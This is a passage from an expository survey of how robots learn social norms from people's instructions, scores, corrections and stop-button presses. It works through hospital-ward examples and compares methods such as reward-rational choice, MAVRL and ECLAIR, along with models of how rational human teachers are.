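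Suppose the robot enters room B instead and the nurse scores it −1. The weights become 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33, and the probabilities become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. If the nurse both rejects room B and instructs the robot to enter room A ("No, room A"), the two changes add up to weights of 1, −1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

The score leaves the robot undecided between rooms A and C. If only room B is off limits, that is correct, and the instruction would make the robot avoid C for no reason.

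### Criticism has no floor

The two kinds of feedback also behave differently when the nurse repeats them. Continuing the example:

| Times repeated | Weight of A after "Enter room A" | Probability of A | Weight of B after a score of −1 | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.67 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 0.80 | −2.46 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.93 | −9.45 | under 0.000001 |

Repeated instructions have less and less effect, because the loss −log π(A) can't fall below zero and its slope flattens as the probability of A approaches 1. With a score of −1, the loss is +log π(B), which falls towards minus infinity as the probability of B approaches zero. It is −1.1 at a probability of one third, −4.6 at 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001. No set of weights minimizes this loss, and each further criticism lowers the weight of B by almost a full point.

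This is a smaller problem during a live lesson, because after three criticisms the robot enters room B only about once in 80 tries, so the nurse rarely has occasion to criticise it again. But a program that stored old criticisms and replayed them until the loss stopped falling would never finish. Hsiung and colleagues call the expression a "pseudo-loss" and describe a memory only for instructions, which avoids the problem.

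A large negative weight may be useful for a strict prohibition, since it keeps the robot out of the isolation room whatever the robot's discount factor. It is more of a problem for mild norms. Suppose the nurse scores parking in the middle of the corridor at −0.4 every time. Even once the robot rarely parks there, each new complaint subtracts nearly 0.4 from the weight, so the weight comes to reflect how often someone complained as well as how much the parking mattered.

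A different formula would prevent this. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) also learns from demonstrated actions and evaluative feedback together, but treats praise and criticism as events to predict. The probability of each depends on the advantage of the robot's latest action, with an allowance for teacher errors. A probability can't exceed 1, so the loss has a lower bound. In a simple version without that allowance, once the robot considers criticism of room B 99% likely, another criticism changes its estimate about a hundredth as much as a completely unexpected one would. The method has a somewhat different purpose, since its robot must also learn how its environment works. It uses only the sign of the feedback, so a nurse couldn't use it to distinguish "bad" from "very bad".

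### One instruction, several weights

With look-ahead, a single instruction changes weights the teacher never mentioned. Take the delivery to Ms. Jones again, with weights of 0 for corridor squares, the isolation room and Ms. Jones's room, a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 1. The corridor route crosses three corridor squares before it reaches her. Its value exceeds that of the short route by

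2.71 · w(corridor) − w(isolation) − 0.17 · w(Jones).

When the nurse says "Take the corridor," one update changes the corridor's weight to +1.36, the isolation room's to −0.5 and Ms. Jones's to −0.09. The robot would now set off down the corridor 98% of the time, as the nurse wanted, but all three weights contribute to that choice. The corridor's weight is the largest because the robot would pass through three squares of it. The weight on arriving at Ms. Jones's door is slightly negative because a lower reward for arriving gives the robot less reason to hurry.

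The algorithm spreads the change across the possible explanations of "go around", in proportion to how strongly each weight affects the choice, so the ambiguity described earlier remains. If the robot were free to turn back, it might also pace the corridor, since collecting 1.36 per step forever is worth about 13.6. The nurse would then need to instruct it to enter Ms. Jones's room or criticize it for dawdling. A learned reward function can contain such loops even when no one has treated praise as reward, and only further teaching removes them.

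### Six artificial teachers

Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm on the board of 5 by 10 coloured squares. The robot had to reach a square of the goal colour while keeping off the prohibited colours, and it had five colour weights to learn. Each training run lasted 100 attempts of at most 100 steps. They ran each condition 50 times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

To measure what the robot had learned, the researchers started it from each of the 50 squares and had it always take its top-rated action, with no randomness. They counted norm violations until the robot returned to a square it had already visited or had covered the whole board. Goal success was the share of starting squares from which it reached the goal within 50 steps. Both measures are needed because a robot that stands still would violate no norms but would also never reach the goal.

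Switching off the randomness during testing makes the robot appear to follow rules better. The forward-looking robot at the desk, which prefers the corridor but still enters the isolation room about one time in five, would score zero violations. This test seems reasonable for judging what the robot has learned, but it gives little indication of how many rules the robot would break during training, when it does act at random.

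Programs did all the teaching. Each one knew the correct rewards and answered according to a fixed strategy:

| Teacher model | What it tells the robot | Depends on the robot's current policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | The best action in this square | No |
| Myopic advantage, raw or ranked | The action's advantage under the teacher's own optimal policy | No |
| Myopic ranked path cost | How good the action is if the robot behaves perfectly from then on, with an extra penalty for an immediate violation | No |
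| Forward-looking advantage, raw or ranked | The action's advantage under the robot's current policy, calculated with a high discount factor | Yes |

"Ranked" means that the program converts the advantages to whole numbers from −2 to 2. This helps because raw advantages become tiny as the robot improves, and a score of 0.01 would barely change the weights.

Human scores also need conversion, because a person, unlike a program, may not assign a 2 by the same rule throughout a session. *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (2023) describes a method called STEADY, which estimates how a person's positive and negative scores are distributed and uses the estimate to rescale them. When people without expertise taught a robot a reaching task, rescaled scores worked better than either raw scores or plain "good" and "bad". A hospital using the 2022 algorithm would probably want to rescale the scores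 from the nurse's button in a similar way before the update.

### Why the far-sighted teacher did worse

Hsiung and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the robot's own discount factor, although one might expect the forward-looking, policy-dependent teacher to be the best because it considers both where an action leads and what the robot can currently do. They varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9. Robots with a high discount factor reached the goal but committed many violations, while those with a low one committed few violations but hardly ever reached the goal.

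The path-cost teacher did much better. Forward-looking robots learned to reach the goal and kept off the prohibited squares. Short-sighted robots reached the goal less often under this teacher as well, but violations stayed low at every discount factor.

Policy-dependent scores can encourage violations partly because beginners make mistakes. Suppose a new robot loses its way in the corridor half the time, so the corridor is worth only 3.6 to it instead of 7.29. The route through the isolation room is worth 6 after the penalty of 3. If the robot picks each route equally often, entering the isolation room has an advantage of about +1.2 and taking the corridor one of −1.2. A teacher that scores by this advantage praises the robot for breaking the rule, because the short cut is worth more to a robot that navigates this poorly. The path-cost teacher assumes perfect behaviour after the present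 step, so it compares 7.29 with 6, prefers the corridor, and adds a penalty for entering the forbidden room.

Hsiung and colleagues mainly blame a mismatch between how the teacher scores the robot and how the robot interprets those scores. The teacher judges the robot with a long-term view and doesn't know its discount factor, while the robot treats each score as information about the immediate consequence of its latest action. That interpretation is correct for the path-cost teacher, which does judge the latest action.

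The update rule may explain why a short-sighted robot fails to learn to reach the goal. When the goal is five moves away, a change of 1 in the goal's weight changes the value of setting off towards it by γ⁴, which is 0.66 for a robot with γ = 0.9 but 0.0001 for one with γ = 0.1. Praise for a step in the right direction therefore hardly changes the short-sighted robot's goal weight, and mostly changes the weight for the colour of the next square. A change in the weight of a prohibited square next to the robot has its full effect at any discount factor, because the square is only one move away. This fits the finding that, under the path-cost teacher, the robot's horizon affected success but not violations.

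However, the comparison doesn't show which difference between the teachers caused the better results. In these experiments, all the policy-dependent teachers were forward-looking and all the myopic ones were policy-independent. The path-cost teacher also added a penalty for violations, which the advantage teacher lacked. Separating these effects would require a myopic teacher that responds to the robot's current policy and a forward-looking one that ignores it, with the extra penalty given to both or neither.

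### When two horizons don't match

Mismatched horizons also cause problems beyond this grid. For example, the potential-based bonuses described earlier prevent loops only at the discount factor the designer used to calculate them. At a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the door and pacing forever were both worth 2.0. If a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 receives the same bonuses, going straight to the door is worth 2.1 and pacing forever is worth about 15.5.

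*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses this effect to show what can go wrong when a program infers rewards from behaviour. Two reward functions can explain a teacher's behaviour equally well under the teacher's discount factor and still rank policies differently under another. The program can't distinguish between them from the behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a model of behaviour makes the same predictions with or without such bonuses, it isn't robust to any error in the discount factor, however small.

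These are worst-case results, and the coloured board is a fairly favourable case. The harmful bonuses need a separate potential for each position, but Hsiung and colleagues allow only one reward per colour. With five reward values for 50 squares, the robot can't represent most of the misleading reward functions. This protection would weaken if designers added features to handle the variety of a real ward.

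*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share one reward function but differ in how far ahead they plan. In its medical example, a clinician who weans patients more aggressively may simply give more weight to immediate changes in their condition. Obvious extensions of older methods can wrongly assign all the experts the same discount factor, but in many applications the differences between experts make it possible to identify both the rewards and the horizons. A robot on a ward with several nurses could in principle learn their horizons this way, provided the nurses want the same things.

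Matching the teacher's horizon is not always best, and a robot that has seen only a few lessons might do better with a shorter one. A smaller discount factor shortens the horizon by making distant rewards matter less. This changes the set of policies the robot can consider, and so its risk of overfitting to a few examples. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore has the program learn the discount factor together with the reward function, and defines the best discount factor by how well the resulting policy performs.

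Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the teacher and the robot one fixed discount factor each. People may instead discount hyperbolically, so that a reward loses value steeply over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that. The researchers suggest studying such teachers, and also using eligibility traces, which pass part of each score back to earlier actions. With traces, a single "good" at Ms. Jones's door would partly credit the turn at the desk, but also any mistakes the robot made on the way.

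### Seventy per cent instruction

For the mixed lessons, Hsiung and colleagues combined the action-only teacher with the path-cost teacher. At every step, the program randomly either instructed or evaluated. They tried seven mixtures, from instruction only to evaluation only.

The robot learned reasonably well from every mix of instruction and evaluation tested. A larger share of instruction tended to keep violations lowest, and a larger share of evaluation tended to increase goal success. The researchers judged 70% instruction and 30% evaluation to be the best compromise, though they described the effect of the exact proportions as modest.

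This result is not enough reason for a hospital to instruct 70% of the time. The closest alternatives tested were 50% and 90%, so the best mixture could lie anywhere between them. The shaded bands around the plotted averages extend a quarter of a standard deviation on each side, so they would contain only about a fifth of the runs if the runs were normally distributed. The "best compromise" also depends on how many missed deliveries one would accept to prevent one entry into an isolation room. If entry could spread an infection, a designer would favour the mixture with the fewest violations, even if the robot sometimes failed to arrive.

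Evaluation may have helped with the goal because path-cost scores carry more information than a named action. The scores run from −2 to 2, so they can distinguish a slightly wasteful move from a terrible one, while an instruction treats every alternative to the named action as equally wrong. If two routes are equally short, naming one discourages the other. The researchers did not test these explanations.

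The experiment shows that instruction and evaluation can shape one reward function without undermining each other. If the teacher's scores had followed a different standard from its instructions, the two could have pulled the weights back and forth, but in the mixed condition both came from programs that agreed about what good behaviour was.

### Feedback on whole rooms

Later in 2022, Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues presented a version of this approach in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*. They again used a simulated grid and several teacher models, and the robot learned to reach its goal with few norm violations. Teachers could now say which rooms were acceptable to pass through, without explaining how to cross them. With this instruction, the robot learned faster and performed better.

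Teaching a robot square by square mixes norms with navigation. "Turn left" may mean that the room ahead is forbidden or that a table is in the way, and the robot has to work out which. Feedback on a whole room concerns only the norm and leaves navigation to the robot, which may already be good at it. It also takes fewer words, because a nurse who has approved the corridor doesn't need to approve every square of it.

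Planning by rooms could also reduce the horizon problem. In the delivery example, the robot with γ = 0.5 preferred the isolation room because that route took two moves and the corridor took four. Both routes have two steps when counted in rooms, first the corridor or the isolation room and then Ms. Jones's room. If the robot also discounts by rooms, the corridor is worth 10γ and the isolation room 10γ − 3, so the robot prefers the corridor at every discount factor. But it then ignores the routes' lengths, so it would have to compare distances separately to choose between two acceptable corridors of very different lengths.

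Rooms are also a convenient unit because the norm in this experiment was about rooms. A norm such as "Don't wake patients" applies instead to how the robot moves, speaks and opens doors, and in the corridor it applies at night but not at noon. Someone would have to decide which larger units suit such a norm before a nurse could give feedback on them.

### Would the algorithm work with people?

The artificial teachers never tired and always knew the right answer. They replied at every step, so 100 attempts of up to 100 steps each could require up to 10,000 replies. A nurse who replied every four seconds would need about 11 hours to give that many. By comparison, sessions with human teachers in Chi and Malle's work on trust had 15 trials. The robot may have learned most of what it needed well before the end, but a practical system would have to learn from far fewer replies.

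The programs also mixed instruction and evaluation at random, while people choose between them for reasons. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that human teachers might therefore do even better. The three-room example gives this some support. Suppose room A is right, and the nurse says "good" when the robot enters it and otherwise tells it to enter A, much as people did with the salad-making robot. Either response raises the probability of A from 0.33 to 0.58. The average probability after one reply is 0.55 with a random mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation, and 0.47 with evaluation alone, because the robot can't tell from "bad" which of the other rooms is right. With the nurse's approach, the robot learns as much as it would from instruction alone, and the nurse doesn't have to name actions it has already got right.

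The algorithm may learn less well from people than Hsiung and colleagues expect. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's scores are policy-dependent, meaning that they depend on how the learner has behaved so far, and the artificial teacher with that property trained robots badly. Hsiung and colleagues are optimistic because people mix methods, but the mixtures they tested contained only policy-independent feedback. If a nurse praises a clumsy robot for progress that includes a small violation, the algorithm will raise the value of the violation. The evidence on people is divided, since most participants in the dog-training experiment of Ho and colleagues judged whether a move was correct or permitted, which is policy-independent feedback. A fair test of the algorithm would include a mixture missing from the 2022 experiments, with instructions after errors and policy-dependent scores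 after successes.

The publication list in Chi (2024) has no title that mentions such a test with human teachers. The group's later experiments with people are about how people choose teaching methods and how much they trust the learner. On the robot side, *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023), by Malle, Rosen, Chi and Ramesh, turned to behaviour trees, in which a robot works through a branching structure of conditions and actions.

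Tarakli (2026) went further and had schoolchildren teach robots that learn by reinforcement. One algorithm interpreted the varied things the children said as feedback, and another replayed experiences offline so that the robot could generalise from them. These algorithms differ from the Brown algorithm of 2022, so the results can't settle whether it would work on a ward, but they do show that researchers can run this kind of experiment with teachers who have no technical training. A modest start for the Brown algorithm would be to let nurses teach the robot on the coloured board and compare their results with those of the programs.

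## Learning from many kinds of feedback and from the teacher's choice

Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm uses one loss for instructions and another for scores. A nurse on a real ward might also push the robot aside or press its stop button. If designers wrote a new loss for every such reaction, they would have to decide how much a push should count compared with a score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for all these kinds of feedback.

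### Every reaction is a choice

Their idea is that a person who reacts to a robot has picked one option out of several, and has probably picked a good one. The designer has to supply two things: the set of options the person could have picked from, and a rule ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. The robot needs this translation because a reward function can score a trip through the ward but not a sentence or a button press. The probability that the person picks option c is then

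P(c|r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(b))),

where the sum runs over all the options b, r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and β is the person's reliability. This is the softmax formula from inverse reinforcement learning, extended to anything a person might do. Bayes' rule again converts it into a probability for each possible reward function.

For an instruction, the options are the things the nurse could have said. "Avoid the isolation room" stands for every route that stays out of the room, and the robot averages the rewards of those routes. Standing still at the desk would also obey this instruction, but a nurse who wanted that would have said so. The formula accounts for this because its sum includes the other things the nurse could have said.

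For a correction, the options are all the pushes the nurse could have given. If the nurse pushes the robot 40 centimetres away from a bed, the robot smoothly bends its planned path to pass through the new point, keeping the same start and end. It then compares this path with those that other pushes would have produced. The nurse could have stopped at 20 centimetres, so the nurse probably wanted the extra distance.

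A person with a stop button can either press it or do nothing. Pressing it represents the robot's path so far followed by staying still, and doing nothing represents the path the robot was about to take.

In a made-up example, the robot earns 10 points for the delivery to Ms. Jones and loses 1 for every move, with no discounting. The corridor route takes four moves, so it earns 6. The short route takes two, so it earns 8 minus the penalty for entering the isolation room. Standing still earns 0. The robot assigns equal probability to penalties of 0, 5 and 20, and β is 1. The nurse either says "Take the corridor" when the only alternative was "Take the short route", or presses the stop button as the robot sets off towards the isolation room.

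| Penalty for entering | Probability before | After "Take the corridor" | After the stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The robot can learn from either reaction to keep out of the room, but it learns much more from the stop button about how bad it would be to go in. A nurse who stops the robot gives up the delivery, which makes sense only if the penalty for entering is greater than 8.

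Jeon and colleagues fit praise and criticism into the same scheme. A score of +1 stands for what the robot did, and −1 stands for what the person had expected it to do. This matches MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge a learner against its past performance.

To combine several reactions, the robot multiplies their probabilities, and each kind of reaction can have its own β. The robot can also calculate which kind of feedback would teach it most and ask for that. In simulations on grids of 25 by 25 squares, Jeon and colleagues found that it was best to ask for demonstrations at first and for comparisons between two paths later, for fine-tuning.

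The weak point is that often only the person knows which options they were choosing between. The table above is wrong, for example, if the nurse pressed the button to make the robot wait for a passing trolley.

### The option the nurse did not use

Multiplying the probabilities treats the kind of feedback as given. That is reasonable when an experimenter decides that today's session will consist of comparisons. But a nurse who can both speak and press a button has made an additional choice, which Jeon and colleagues call the "meta-choice" and treat as further evidence about the reward. They model it with the same formula:

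P(type i|r) = exp(β₀ · Eᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · Eⱼ).

Eᵢ is the reward the person can expect from using feedback of type i, and β₀ measures how well people choose between types.

This can change the robot's conclusions a lot. Suppose the robot in the last example also gives a 1% chance that both routes carry a penalty of 20, perhaps because someone has spilled something in the corridor. The three original possibilities share the other 99%. If the robot compares pressing the button only with doing nothing, the nurse's choice raises the probability of trouble on both routes from 1% to 3%. If it also considers that the nurse could have said "Take the corridor" and didn't, the probability rises to 86% (with β₀ = 1). A nurse who only wanted to keep the robot out of the isolation room would have sent it by the corridor so that the medication still got delivered.

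The nurse may also have pressed the button because it was easier than finding the right words. Jeon and colleagues note that one could extend the formula to include the person's effort, but the basic version leaves it out.

In a test on a small grid, a simulated person could correct a robot's path around lava or switch the robot off. When every correction led through lava, a robot that considered the person's meta-choice between correcting it and switching it off became more confident that lava was bad. When a safe correction was available and the person used it, the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered, since the person could have switched it off instead. It made better choices in new grids than a robot that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew with β₀.

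The simulated people chose their feedback using the same formula the robot used to interpret it, so this experiment shows how much information the meta-choice could carry if real people behaved that way. When the simulated people picked a feedback type at random but the robot assumed they had a reason, the robot drew badly wrong conclusions. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly between types.

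### When the switch is about the robot

Real teachers switch between instruction and evaluation systematically, so random choice is probably not the main problem with them. Experiments by Chi and Malle and by Huang and colleagues suggest that they switch largely because of how the robot is performing. The meta-choice formula covers only part of this. It predicts more corrections when the robot is about to do something bad, because a correction then improves the outcome more, but it has no term for the robot's past performance or the teacher's opinion of the robot.

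Here is an invented example of what can go wrong. A teacher instructs 80% of the time when the robot looks incompetent and 30% otherwise, and evaluates the rest of the time. The norm's strictness doesn't affect this choice. But the robot's designers assumed that teachers instruct 80% of the time when a norm is strict and 30% when it is mild. The robot initially considers the norm equally likely to be strict or mild.

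After one instruction, the robot puts the probability of a strict norm at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. The arithmetic is correct, but if the teacher was equally likely to consider the robot competent or incompetent, 73% is the probability that the teacher considers it incompetent. The teacher's choice to instruct is not evidence about the norm, though the instruction's wording may well be.

The error grows with repetition:

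| Stage | Instructions in the session's ten trials | Robot's probability that the norm is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | – | 50% |
| After a first session, in which the robot looks incompetent | 8 | 99.5% |
| After a second session, in which it looks competent | 3 | 38% |
| After a third session, in which it looks competent | 3 | 0.2% |

As the robot got better at following the norm, the teacher gave fewer instructions. The robot concluded that the norm hardly mattered, although the norm had not changed. It might then start breaking the norm, look incompetent again, and receive another burst of instructions.

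The robot can avoid this error by including its own performance in its model of the teacher. A robot that knows it has been making mistakes would expect many instructions whatever the norm, so in this example its estimate would correctly stay at 50%. If the norm's strictness also affects how often the teacher gives instructions, the robot can still learn from the teacher's choice. Suppose the teacher instructs an incompetent-looking robot 90% of the time under a strict norm and 70% under a mild one, and a competent-looking robot 40% and 20% of the time. An instruction then raises the probability of a strict norm from 50% to 56% if the robot looks incompetent and to 67% if it looks competent. The instruction is stronger evidence in the second case because the teacher would normally have let the robot try.

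A designer who doesn't know how teachers choose which kind of feedback to give would do better to have the robot ignore that choice and learn only from the feedback itself. The robot then misses some information, but it avoids drawing false conclusions from the choice.

### Six kinds of feedback from a simulator

Recent work on combining feedback mostly ignores the teacher's choice, because the experimenters decide how much of each kind the robot receives. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons between two stretches of behaviour, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between two descriptions. A description here gives a reward value to a cluster of similar situations and actions.

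They trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six involved moving a simulated body, such as a walker or a swimmer, one a robot arm, and three driving in traffic. Each dataset had 10,000 stretches of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters. Programs with access to the true reward generated all the feedback.

Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did better for the swimmer. In three environments, some kinds of feedback led to behaviour as good as an expert program's. Comparisons between stretches of behaviour, the standard method for training language models on human feedback, did no better than several alternatives. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, models trained on descriptions were also less affected than those trained on ratings or comparisons.

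These results probably overstate how useful descriptions are, because the simulator produced each description by averaging the true rewards in a cluster. No nurse could do this with much precision even once, let alone 10,000 times. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

They also found that a reward model can agree closely with the true reward and still train a robot badly, as happened with a simulated four-legged "ant". A simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with reward models that agreed with the true reward much less. A hospital therefore has to watch how a robot behaves when it uses a learned reward function, as well as check how closely the function's scores match the nurses' opinions.

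Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of the separate models, either equally or with more weight on the more certain predictions. In one running task, the combination matched the best single kind. In a walking task, it did no better than the average of the single kinds, and sometimes did worse.

### One reward behind all the feedback

Averaging two good reward models can produce a bad one, because reward functions that lead to the same behaviour can use different scales or differ by bonuses that cancel out over time. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a single reward model on all the feedback at once.

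Their neural network outputs an estimated reward for every situation and action, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for how probable the feedback would be if the estimated rewards were correct. The program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the network to increase the total. Demonstrations and comparisons use softmax formulas like the ones above. For ratings, the program learns the person's cutoffs between grades, so the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 need not be equal.

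Stops work differently than in the framework of Jeon and colleagues. Instead of comparing two paths, Baur and colleagues model a supervisor who gradually loses patience. If the supervisor has not intervened before step τ, the probability of a stop at that step is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δₜ).

Δₜ is how much worse the action at step t was than the best one available, λ is how unforgiving the supervisor is, and ρ sets how quickly old mistakes come to count for less. With λ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δₜ = 1 at every step, the probability that the supervisor stops the robot is 18% at the first step, 26% at the second and 30% at the third. The timing is also informative, because an early stop suggests a serious mistake and a late one suggests a series of small ones.

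Baur and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds and three standard control tasks, with ten runs of each. They again simulated all the feedback. They scored performance on a scale where 0 matches a robot that acts at random and 100 matches a robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | One model trained on all four kinds | Average of separately trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 100.0 | 54.9 |
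| Grid with sparse rewards | 100.0 | 94.1 |
| Grid with a trap | 95.3 | 47.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 93.5 | 59.9 |

Joint training was clearly better than averaging, but it is less clear that four kinds of feedback are better than one. In the spacecraft task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, better than training on the true reward. The four-kind model also received more feedback in total than the single-kind models. When Baur and colleagues gave every model the same total amount, mixtures still matched or beat the best single kind in the control tasks, but in the grids, one informative kind often did better than small amounts of several.

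The clearest benefit of mixing kinds of feedback is protection against wrong assumptions about the teacher. In two of the grids, Baur and colleagues made one kind of feedback noisier than the program assumed, or changed how readily the supervisor pressed stop. Models trained only on the affected kind fell to between 10% and 79% of their normal performance. The model trained on all four kinds kept at least 90% of its normal performance when the problem was in the comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it was in the demonstrations. On a ward, this would be a reason to check the nurses' demonstrations with particular care.

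The program does not need hand-set weights for the different kinds of feedback, but it still needs assumptions about how reliable each kind is. It also assumes that the kinds are independent once the reward is known, which is false when a nurse presses stop because three instructions have just failed.

### Three messages in one remark

*Teachable Robots for Education* (Tarakli, 2025) addresses the practical problem that people mix several kinds of feedback in one remark. "No, you should have knocked, now wait" contains a judgement, a correction and an instruction for the next step. Tarakli's system, ECLAIR, uses a language model to separate the three, and the robot then handles each differently.

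A judgement of +1 or −1 moves the value of the robot's last action towards that score, much as in TAMER. A correction moves the value of the action the robot should have taken towards +1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and all values starting at 0, the remark above would lower the value of entering silently to −0.5 and raise the value of knocking to +0.5. The instruction "Now wait" overrides the robot's next choice without changing any value.

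Tarakli designed ECLAIR with children in mind, but has so far tested it with 12 adults. They taught a small wheeled robot to fetch a cube on a 5-by-5 grid and put it down in the right place. Each person taught it once by speaking and once with "correct" and "incorrect" buttons on a tablet, with eight attempts each time. Tarakli reports over 70% greater task success with speech. People gave less spoken feedback as the robot improved, but gave about the same amount throughout with the buttons. When speaking, they mostly judged the last action or named the next one, and rarely said what the robot should have done.

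The comparison changed two things at once, since people could both speak freely and give more kinds of feedback. The robot also does whatever the teacher says next, so its success during the lesson partly reflects the teacher's steering. The drop in feedback suggests the robot learned, but a final test with a silent teacher would have shown this more directly.

ECLAIR does not learn a reward function, so its robot can't work out a new route when somebody moves the cube's target. Its language model could still sort a nurse's remarks for a system that does learn a reward function. In tests, the model sorted 20 recorded remarks about equally well with differently worded prompts, and when Tarakli translated the remarks into Arabic, French, Spanish and Italian.

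### Are teachers just noisy?

Most of these methods assume that teachers are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose well but make random mistakes. This assumption is convenient because it needs only one number, β, and applies to almost any kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for it. If all we know about people is that they settle for good enough, falling short of the best possible reward by ε on average, then the softmax formula is the probability distribution that fits this description while assuming the least beyond it. A larger ε means a smaller β.

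Often, though, we know more than that about how a person makes mistakes. A nurse might send the robot down the corridor on every trip out of habit, although the short route is better by 1. If a robot with β = 1 is deciding whether the short route or the corridor is better by 1, each instruction multiplies the odds in favour of the corridor by 2.7. After ten trips the odds are about 22,000 to 1. The formula allows for mistakes but treats them as independent, which makes ten identical mistakes in a row very unlikely.

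Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that noisily rational models predict well in new environments when people are close to optimal, but fail when people are systematically suboptimal. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue more broadly that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. People tend to instruct a struggling robot and evaluate a competent one, which is a good example of why the models should be dynamic.

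One reply is to keep the formula and measure β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations and a user study in which fitting β to real data for each kind of feedback improved the learned rewards, even when people had systematic biases. Overestimating people's rationality made the learned rewards much worse. In the corridor example, if β is lowered from 1 to 0.1, the odds after ten trips are 2.7 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. But they reach 22,000 to 1 after 100 trips, so a lower β only delays the mistake. It also makes the robot learn more slowly from nurses who do have good reasons.

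*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes letting β vary with the situation. A robot could then trust a nurse's directions less in a part of the building the nurse rarely visits. Within each situation, though, mistakes are still random in this model.

Laidlaw and Dragan propose a model that predicts whole policies instead of separate choices. It therefore treats a person who has made a mistake once as likely to make it again, and it can count ten identical instructions as one habit. The model adapts to a person within a single session. In their experiments, it predicted people's behaviour as well as models that imitate human data, but used far less of that data.

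None of these repairs was designed for the choice between instructing and evaluating, which is often not a mistake. Researchers could test how much a norm's strictness affects that choice by having people teach strict and mild norms to robots with identical records of success and failure. If people instruct equally often in both cases, a robot should not treat the choice as evidence of how strict the norm is.

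## What a reward function leaves out of a norm

Most of the methods described so far turn a nurse's instructions and scores into a reward function. Even a robot that interprets every remark correctly can learn only the parts of a norm that a reward function can represent. A norm has a context, an action, a deontic force, a prevalence and a community that holds it, but a reward function only assigns one number to each situation and action.

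Researchers disagree about how much these omissions matter. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that rewards are general enough to describe an ideal ethical robot. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, answer that rewards inferred from behaviour are not enough, and that robots should store norms explicitly. Malle and colleagues want the robot to plan with numbers that measure deontic force, or how strongly a norm requires or forbids an action.

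### Context and strength

A reward function can depend on context if the robot's description of its situation includes that context, but combinations of features make this difficult. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and speaking in a patient's room has a weight of −0.5. The robot should still answer when the patient asks it something. A separate weight for "the patient has asked a question" doesn't help, because it adds the same amount whether the robot answers or stays silent. The designer needs a combined feature, "speaking after a question", with its own positive weight. Ten yes-or-no features already allow 1,024 combinations.

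Malle and colleagues propose giving each context its own small set of norms and its own decision process, with a hierarchy connecting them. Any action that a context's set doesn't include counts as irrelevant there. This keeps each set short, but somebody still has to identify the contexts.

The size of a reward can express deontic force, but only relative to the other rewards. A penalty of 3 is severe if a delivery is worth 1 and trivial if it is worth 1,000. Malle and colleagues add that the benefits of a task and the value of a norm are hard to measure in the same units. A robot can measure the time or energy it saves, and a kilowatt-hour will be the same amount of energy next year. Nobody can measure the value of politeness that way, and a community may change its mind about how much politeness matters.

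They therefore suggest measuring everything, including efficiency, in deontic force. The robot would learn from the community how much speed to give up for politeness. This gives the numbers a meaning people can discuss, since a nurse can say whether waking a patient is worse than being late, but not how many points of reward either is worth.

### Who follows a norm and who demands it

A reward function does not represent prevalence separately, so a robot that infers rewards from behaviour mixes prevalence up with force. Suppose everyone on a ward strictly demands that people disinfect their hands at each door, but busy staff do so only 70% of the time. A robot that applies the softmax formula with β = 1 will infer that the reward for disinfecting is 0.85 higher than the reward for not disinfecting. If staff complied 95% of the time, it would infer a difference of 2.94, even though the demand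 is equally strict.

Averaging people's scores into a single number also hides who wants what. If one nurse out of ten scores an action −1 and the other nine score it 0, the average is −0.1, the same as if all ten had scored it −0.1. But the first pattern looks like one nurse's taste, and the second looks like a mild norm. Malle and colleagues say that even sophisticated inverse reinforcement learning doesn't make this distinction, although some norm-learning systems do account for how behaviour varies across people.

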